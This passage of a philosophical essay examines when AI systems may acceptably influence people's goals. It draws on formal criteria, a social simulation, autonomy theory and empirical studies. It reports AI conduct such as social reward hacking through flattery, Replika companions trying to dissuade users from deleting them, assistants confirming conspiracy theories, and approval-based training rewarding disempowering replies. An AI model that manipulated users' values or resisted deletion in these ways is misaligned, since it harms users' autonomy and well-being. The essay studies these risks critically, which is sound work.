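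A defender of formulas can reply that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as how the influence works and whether it deceives anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but answer that in practice nobody could list everything relevant and elicit it from people as rewards. So a designer probably has to make some direct judgements about kinds of influence.

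### Approval from every self

The most cautious criterion is Carroll and colleagues' own. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become prefers it to inaction, or at least likes it as much:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward that θ expects from policy π, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass the test, ParetoUD chooses one for which no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. (The name combines the economist Vilfredo Pareto's with "UD", for "unambiguous desirability".) An advantage of the test is that it doesn't require comparing one self's expected rewards with another's.

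The criterion works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career, and Taylor would then prefer that one. But Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, and would still think so after taking up either career. The criterion therefore allows the system to encourage either one. It doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary choice by the system could settle Taylor's working life.

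In most of the other examples, the criterion permits only inaction. The original Bob gets 10 for each step of inaction and −100 for each step of influence, so he vetoes anything but inaction. The tired Diana vetoes the trainer for the same reason. Each possible self with a different opinion adds a veto, including selves the person would become only under a policy nobody would choose.

An assistant doesn't need the selves' approval to do nothing, because inaction is the baseline against which they compare its other options. To help a gambler quit, it would need the consent of the self who wants to carry on. If he refuses, the assistant has to leave him to gamble, even if the self who had quit would be appalled. Requiring consent in this way favours whatever would happen without the assistant's help, which may be good or bad.

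Unanimous approval may also permit too much. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who always drinks one unit less water a day than he aims for. He aims for two units and drinks one. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this, even though Charlie is now anxious and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

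### Acceptable help

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive notion of the best action when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic that AI systems could give acceptable help, because people manage this without a theory of changing selves. They compare the problem to combining different people's preferences. Theorists have proved that no method of doing so satisfies every reasonable requirement, yet people still make decisions together.

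The optimism seems justified for ordinary changes of mind. Tom's friend asks him what he wants in June and forgets about the asphalt. A helper can also look for a step that keeps both goals possible. If Tom still can't decide by Friday, his assistant could ask the contractor to hold the price for another week.

Human helpers, however, have advantages that an AI system may lack. Tom's friend is one influence on him among many, he can tell her when she goes too far, and she doesn't gain much by changing him. A system that talks to him every day, and that developers have trained on his satisfaction, may affect whether he finds its help acceptable. The converted Bob, for example, is happy with what happened to him. If "acceptable" means acceptable to the person afterwards, we return to the final criterion, and if it means acceptable to everyone he might become, we return to ParetoUD.

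A more promising interpretation is that help is acceptable because of how the helper acts, whether or not she has found the right preferences to maximize. Instead of making a promise with no end date, the nobleman's wife could have promised to make him wait a year, and listen to the peasants, before she would consent to revoke the document. Alice's assistant could remind her of her first request, hold her to it until the next day, and then do as she asks. Terms like these make people consider their earlier goals before they change course.

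This suggests that a helper should normally serve a person's present goals, and give earlier ones extra weight when the person asked for that in advance and set limits on it. She should not treat the person's later approval as support for her choice if she caused that approval. These defaults don't resolve the nobleman's case, because he set no limits and his wife still has to decide which of his goals to serve.

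### Lock-in across a population

Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "reward lock-in" from "value lock-in", which other writers use for whole societies whose values become fixed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, connect the individual case with the social one. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose norms keep changing. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, V. The assistant keeps a model of them, M, which it updates at each step:

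M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ determines how quickly the model, M, catches up with the person's values, V. Her values change through random exploration and her neighbours' influence. They also move towards an environment, E, which represents the values that would currently serve her best. The assistant pulls them towards the values she used to have, by α(M − V). Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant influences her, not how well it follows her wishes.

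For one person and one assistant in an environment that moves at a constant speed, the person settles at a fixed distance behind:

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × movement of the environment per step

where w is how strongly she learns from the environment. With the paper's default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no pull on her. At the default alignment strength of 0.1 she is 40 steps behind, and at 0.4 she is 100 steps behind. Faster updating helps, because raising λ to 0.4 at the higher strength brings the lag back to 40 steps.

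Tomašev and colleagues also moved the environment suddenly and compared assistant influence strengths of 0.1 and 0.5. The weakly influenced population recovered quickly. The other stayed far from the new environment but kept using its assistants heavily, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. They describe this population as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. With the default settings, their equations for a single pair imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without any pull from the assistant, every 32 steps at a strength of 0.1, and every 89 at 0.5. Lock-in in this model is therefore long but not permanent if the environment stays still after the shift.

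The delay can become worse if institutions follow what people currently value. In that case the environment's own speed falls from v₀ to

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where κ is how quickly institutions respond. If κ equals w, and λ is 0.1, the environment moves at half its original speed when the assistants have no pull, at a third when α is 0.1, and at a sixth when α is 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". People's assistants hold them back, and their slowness holds back the institutions they would otherwise be adapting to.

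In the model, distinct communities can also lose their values even when there is no assistant. If two groups need opposite values and social influence is much stronger than individual learning, both groups converge on an average that suits neither. In an extension of the model, values that an AI developer chooses centrally can have a similar effect.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and no real users took part. The model's assistants can pull people only towards their past values, so a stronger pull should be expected to leave people further behind. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to Pettigrew's proposal, because an assistant that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. A real assistant might also introduce her to new ideas, or push her towards values she never had. Still, unlike examples such as Bob's, the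 model shows how an influence that seems minor for each person could slow a whole society.

As a remedy, they suggest an assistant that reduces its influence when a person falls out of step with the environment, and updates its model of her more quickly. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take a related approach for individual users. They treat alignment as managing how a person's values develop over the long term, to keep that development coherent and grounded. Both proposals recognize that a fixed target goes out of date, but both need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones.

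In the simulation, E is that standard, so a person does better by definition as her values get closer to it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity. But an assistant that followed their remedy would weaken its support for people's values exactly when those values were unpopular or inconvenient. If E is the outlook that serves a landowner best in the nobleman's society, the nobleman would count as adapting successfully when his ideals faded, and his wife's refusal would count as holding him back.

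## When is it acceptable to influence another person's goals?

An assistant would influence the nobleman's goals whether it eased him away from his ideals or kept reminding him of them. Anyone who helps other people form or keep their goals cannot avoid influencing those goals, so the question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Sour grapes

Circumstances can change what people want without anyone intending it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that has changed to fit the options open to him. Elster thought such preferences were a serious problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose Irene's friends can no longer get to her house, and after a while she says she never cared much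 for company. The council could then cancel the bus that used to bring them, and she would say she had lost nothing.

Elster did not object to people deliberately learning to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. He regarded this as a way of planning one's own character. The fox, by contrast, doesn't notice that he has changed. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both town and country and learned that she prefers the town will usually still prefer it when she is free to go back to the country. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns. One possible test is therefore to restore the bus and see whether Irene starts inviting people again. But after twenty years alone she might not, even if her preference was adaptive.

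Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described two Indian women who had long accepted bad treatment as part of a woman's lot. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and did not protest. Nussbaum proposed a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence, as a standard that doesn't depend on such preferences. She argued that a government should secure these for Jayamma whether or not she asks for them, and let her decide how to use them.

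Serene Khader agrees that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, but she warns against concluding that those people can't think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she considers women who eat less so that their husbands and sons can eat more. Such a woman may believe she deserves less, but she may also be making the best bargain open to her, because her security depends on her husband's and sons' goodwill. An outsider who assumes the first explanation will give her lessons in self-respect when she needs an income. Khader therefore treats a harmful preference as a reason for suspicion, and for a conversation in which the woman helps decide what, if anything, should change.

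This seems the right way to treat her, but someone still has to judge which preferences are harmful enough to raise suspicion. A woman used to deferring may also defer to the aid worker.

### A teacher and a recruiter

People also change each other's goals on purpose. Suppose Joel is eighteen and has just moved to a new town. A music teacher might lend him recordings, praise his ear and introduce him to a choir. Or a cult recruiter might invite him to supper, praise his seriousness and introduce him to the members. In either case, by the following summer Joel spends his evenings with his new companions, rarely sees his old friends and thinks he has found the best thing in his life.

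Most people would be glad about the teacher and worried about the recruiter. Music may well be good for Joel and the cult bad for him, but judging influence only by whether the goal is worth having doesn't help when people disagree about that, and it would allow the teacher to use the recruiter's methods. At least four tests don't depend on the goal's worth.

| Test | The influence is acceptable if | Joel the musician | Joel the recruit |
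|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | He wants to have the desire he has acquired | Passes | Passes if his conversion is thorough |
| Acceptance of its history | He would accept how he came to have it | Passes | Depends on his view of the cult's methods once he knows them |
| Standing and relationships | He keeps enough independence, security and say over his life | Passes | Fails if the cult controls his home and money |
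| Openness and reversibility | He can see what is happening, and can slow, stop or redirect it | Passes | Fails if the cult hides its aims or punishes doubt |

The idea of endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict who hates his craving still has it, but he doesn't identify with it. Joel would be in a similar state if he slipped off to meetings and despised himself for going. The case is harder if Joel is glad to go, because a skilled recruiter changes both what he wants and what he thinks about wanting it. Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter what caused him to do so. He may be right that the desire is then Joel's own, but the recruiter could still have treated Joel unacceptably.

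John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) adds a condition about how a desire was formed. On his account, a desire is a person's own if he did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if he had attended to it. His reflection must also be reasonably rational and unimpaired. A cult recruit who learned that the members had rehearsed their friendliness might well object. But he might also say that his old life was so empty that any means of rescuing him was justified, which is what the cult taught him to think. Christman can answer that the cult has impaired the recruit's reflection, but a musician's reflection changes too, so we need a way to tell impaired reflection from reflection that has merely changed.

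The test can also be too strict. A pianist whose father made her practise even when she was in tears may resent how she came to the piano but still love it, and that love seems to be her own. Her father may still have acted wrongly, so whether a goal is someone's own is a separate question from whether the influence behind it was acceptable.

Theorists of relational autonomy look at a person's social position as well as his state of mind. Marina Oshana argued in "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998) that someone under another's control lacks autonomy, however content he is. If the cult owns Joel's flat, holds his savings and decides whom he may see, his contentment doesn't show that he is autonomous. This account explains what is troubling about the Deferential Wife better than a test of her attitudes could. But it also implies that a monk who has thought hard about his vow of obedience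 lacks autonomy. And it may not explain what is wrong with a recruiter lying to Joel if Joel is rich, well connected and still independent at the time. Khader also warns that if we decide people in weak positions aren't autonomous, we may stop listening to them.

The test of openness and reversibility comes from work on AI. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good, much as an election's legitimacy doesn't depend on who wins. She provisionally proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more they can correct its course along the way. Joel can skip choir practice, argue with the teacher or take up football without being punished.

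However, some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be corrected halfway. A person may also sensibly sign up for a course knowing that she will want to leave in the second week. And the freedom to stop does little for someone who has lost the wish to. A cult may let its members leave because it has already changed what they want. But sociologists have found that many recruits do leave. Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) reported that the great majority of people who attended the Unification Church's workshops never joined, and that many who joined later left. Recruitment can therefore be objectionable even when people are able to resist it, for example because the recruiter conceals whom he works for.

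Other cases fall in between. If a video site had introduced Joel to music by playing him one concert after another, nobody would have deceived or threatened him, and he could have closed the page at any time. But he would not have set out to learn about music, and nothing would have prompted him to ask whether he wanted to spend his evenings this way.

The tests work better as reasons for suspicion than as definitions. Another useful check is whether the influence would still work if it were explained honestly. The teacher can tell Joel that she is praising him to keep him going until he hears what she hears. A recruiter who admitted that the group flatters newcomers to make them dependent would probably lose most of them. Mara could have told Tom that she wanted his half of the plot for vegetables, and the neighbour would still have had nowhere to sit. If she told him the truth without exaggerating,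 her mixed motives don't make what she did manipulation.

### Five conditions for an AI system

Kanwal and Tran try to turn considerations like these into limits on what an AI system may do. They think influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they don't ask designers to eliminate it. Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, which designers and institutions control. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and may do so only in ways that meet five conditions:

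1. Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments and values.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret how things went by more than a set amount.
3. Bounded influence: it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
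5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Joel's two years are a hard test for these conditions. Inner coherence could favour the cult, because a recruit who has given up every other ambition may have very few inner conflicts, whereas a musician who also hopes to be an engineer may have a serious one. Reflective endorsement could favour it too, because it relies on the preferences Joel has at the end, when he is delighted. The same difficulty arises with Frankfurt's test and with serving a person's final preferences.

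Bounded influence is meant to prevent such results. If Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline, Kanwal and Tran require that

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a limit for each step. Suppose a system shifts Joel's preferences by 2 units in the first week of a year, and the shift lasts. It uses 2 × 52, or 104, of the budget. The same shift in the last week uses only 2. The budget therefore penalizes lasting lessons far more than late nudges, which is a strange way to treat a teacher. Kanwal and Tran intend δ as a speed limit, but as they write it, it limits how far Joel is from the baseline at any moment. A sudden change and a gradual one that end at the same distance would both meet it or both break it.

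What this condition permits depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention, the condition restricts the teacher as tightly as the recruiter. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison might instead be with a human tutor. That is sensible, but it requires the designer to decide first that a tutor's influence is acceptable. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. For example, an assistant would meet that baseline if it left Jayamma as resigned to her wages as she would have been without it.

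Epistemic integrity does better because it rules out a recruiter who lies about the group, though not one who tells no lies and surrounds a lonely boy with affection. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their conditions are the only right ones, and they leave the baseline, the measures and the size of the limits for later work. They think requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a translation tool would need less scrutiny than a companion system.

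### Should anyone regulate people's values?

Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as a control problem in the engineer's sense of keeping a changing system, which here includes a person's values, within limits. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished our ordinary dealings with people, in which we argue with them, thank them and resent them, from an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as something to manage, cure or train. A friend who disagrees with Tom tells him so. An assistant that estimated his values and calculated how far it could shift them this month would be managing him, even if the shift was small and did him good.

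A defender can reply that most of the regulation applies to the system. We already restrict what advertisers may say to children and what doctors may do to persuade patients, and few people think this insults the children or the patients. If a system will affect Tom's values anyway, refusing to limit its influence leaves him exposed to whatever its training happened to produce.

The reply works for only some of the conditions. Limits on deception and on the extent of influence protect Tom from the system, but the condition of inner coherence could give the system a reason to make his values more consistent for him. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may support coherence by helping people to deliberate. But Tom may be right to remain torn between the band and the garden, and it isn't obvious that a machine should try to change that. Within the limits, the system may also still steer him toward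 whatever it estimates is best for his well-being. Regulation of this kind is easier to accept if Tom can find out what the limits are, contest them, and turn the steering off.

### Preferences that form within a relationship

Limits on influence are harder to apply when someone is attached to the system that influences her. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that people increasingly form their preferences together with AI systems, within what they experience as relationships. Such a relationship can change both what a person wants and how she judges whether she is getting it.

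Kirk and colleagues think the user's perception is what counts, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything. They list three features of close relationships: what each party does affects the other, neither can be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges shape later ones. They expect systems that remember their users and carry out tasks for them to seem closer on all three counts.

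They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system trained to get high ratings or long conversations may use social cues, such as flattery, to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that achieve those aims but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it. Some Replika companions have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Some users also grieve when a company closes or alters a companion. These users can leave whenever they like, but leaving hurts, so the process is less reversible than it looks.

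Kirk and colleagues also describe three dilemmas within a person. With a companion, what pleases her now may conflict with what helps her later. The companion may help her make decisions while shaping the preferences behind them. It may also comfort her when she is lonely while making human company, with its friction and compromise, seem less worth the trouble. They don't claim to resolve these dilemmas, and they say legitimate preference change remains hard to distinguish from undue influence. They also point out that most research on how people respond to such systems relies on single sessions, which can't show how a relationship changes anyone.

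### Experiments on users' views

The best recent evidence on writing assistants concerns people's views on public questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, the paper reports, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

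Most participants did not realize that the assistant had influenced them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that the control group showed no such shift, and that warning people about the bias or explaining it afterwards did not reduce the effect. This is a problem for the idea that influence is acceptable if it persists after the person has been told about it honestly. It may persist because she has judged it reasonable, or because knowing about it gives her no way to resist.

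*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the shift might happen. The interface draws a writer's attention to the assistant's suggestion while she is working out what to say, and the suggestion affects which ideas seem natural to pursue next. She then rewrites it in her own tone and adds her own experiences, so the assistant's framing becomes part of her own reasoning. The study can't establish that this process causes the shift, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated. But the account fits the earlier experiments in which people defended altered answers to a questionnaire and then shifted their views towards those answers. If this account is right, asking the writer whether she endorses her view will reveal little, because she has just supplied the reasons for it.

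The experiments don't show whether anyone's goals changed. Someone may turn against the death penalty because she now doubts that it deters murder, or because she now cares more about the risk of executing an innocent person. A survey that records only her conclusion can't show which reason changed her mind. Participants also took the survey straight after the writing task, so the change in their attitudes might not last.

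Another experiment is more clearly about beliefs. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of trials where the system disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of trials where it agreed. Interacting with the system also made their own judgements more biased. They had no stake in whether the faces were sad, so there is no reason to think their goals changed.

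### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. It reports randomized trials with 3,534 participants, some of whom used AI models over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, which is the "dose" in the title.

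People found relationship-seeking AI models appealing at first but enjoyed them less over the weeks. Even so, their signs of attachment and their intentions to seek AI companionship in future increased. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most enjoyment and attachment. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. Participants also came to see relationship-seeking models more as friends than as tools, and changed their beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

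People's intention to seek companionship grew even though they were enjoying it less, so the growth is hard to explain as a discovery that companionship was more enjoyable than they had expected. The intention could still rest on a new belief, for instance that the model was a friend who deserved loyalty. Wanting to go back to something also isn't always a new final end. A person may open the app out of habit and wish that she didn't. If so, she resembles Frankfurt's addict more than Joel in his choir, and the influence fails even the easiest of the four tests. The trials are good evidence that a few weeks with an AI system can change what people are drawn to, but not that this can change what they value.

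### Real conversations

Experiments show what can happen when researchers design a system to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, from a week in December 2025. Most of the researchers worked at or with Anthropic. They used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

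They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first even though she cares more about the forest, which would distort her value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position, which would distort her action.

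It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A conversation had severe potential for distorting value judgements if, for example, the user systematically left moral judgement to the assistant. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in ten thousand.

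The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of use. On value judgements, users typically asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the assistant gave one, which they seldom disputed. Unlike Joel, whom the recruiter seeks out, these users asked to be told what to think.

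Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the potential had become real for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. They found no such cases for value judgements in this sample. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed. Others sent partners or relatives messages it had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

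That last result is weak evidence that assistants leave people's values alone. The method relied on users recognizing the harm and saying so in the same conversation, and Sharma and colleagues warn that people can lose touch with their values for years before they notice. The definition also compares a person's judgement with the values she currently has, so it covers someone whom an assistant has talked out of her own view. But if the assistant had given her a new value, her judgements might fit it perfectly and she would have nothing to regret, so a study designed this way would probably miss that her goals had changed.

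The classifications are also approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, but many of these could still have differed by one level. The results come from one company's product, and other assistants may attract different users and respond to them differently.

### Training on approval

Developers often train assistants partly on people's ratings, so users' ratings of these conversations matter. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period. The increase may reflect changes in the models, in who gave feedback or in what users were willing to disclose, and the data can't separate these explanations. Users also gave such conversations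 a thumbs up more often than average, whatever the kind of distortion.

This suggests that training on approval could reward replies that disempower people. It doesn't show that people like being disempowered, since they may simply like getting a clear answer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them think the question through.

Developers train assistants with the help of preference models, which predict the replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to choose among them. The rate of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. So the model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged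 replies that take over people's judgements. The prompts were unlike normal use, and the researchers did not train an assistant on the results.

The ratings were different where there were signs that distortion had actually happened. Users gave fewer thumbs up than average when the assistant had distorted their actions or value judgements, probably because the signs included regret. (Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations evidently included some distorted value judgements.) Users gave more thumbs up than average when the assistant had distorted their beliefs, and most users in the December sample who had adopted such beliefs still held them. A developer who relies on user approval will therefore learn about influence that people regret, but will tend to count influence they have accepted as a success.
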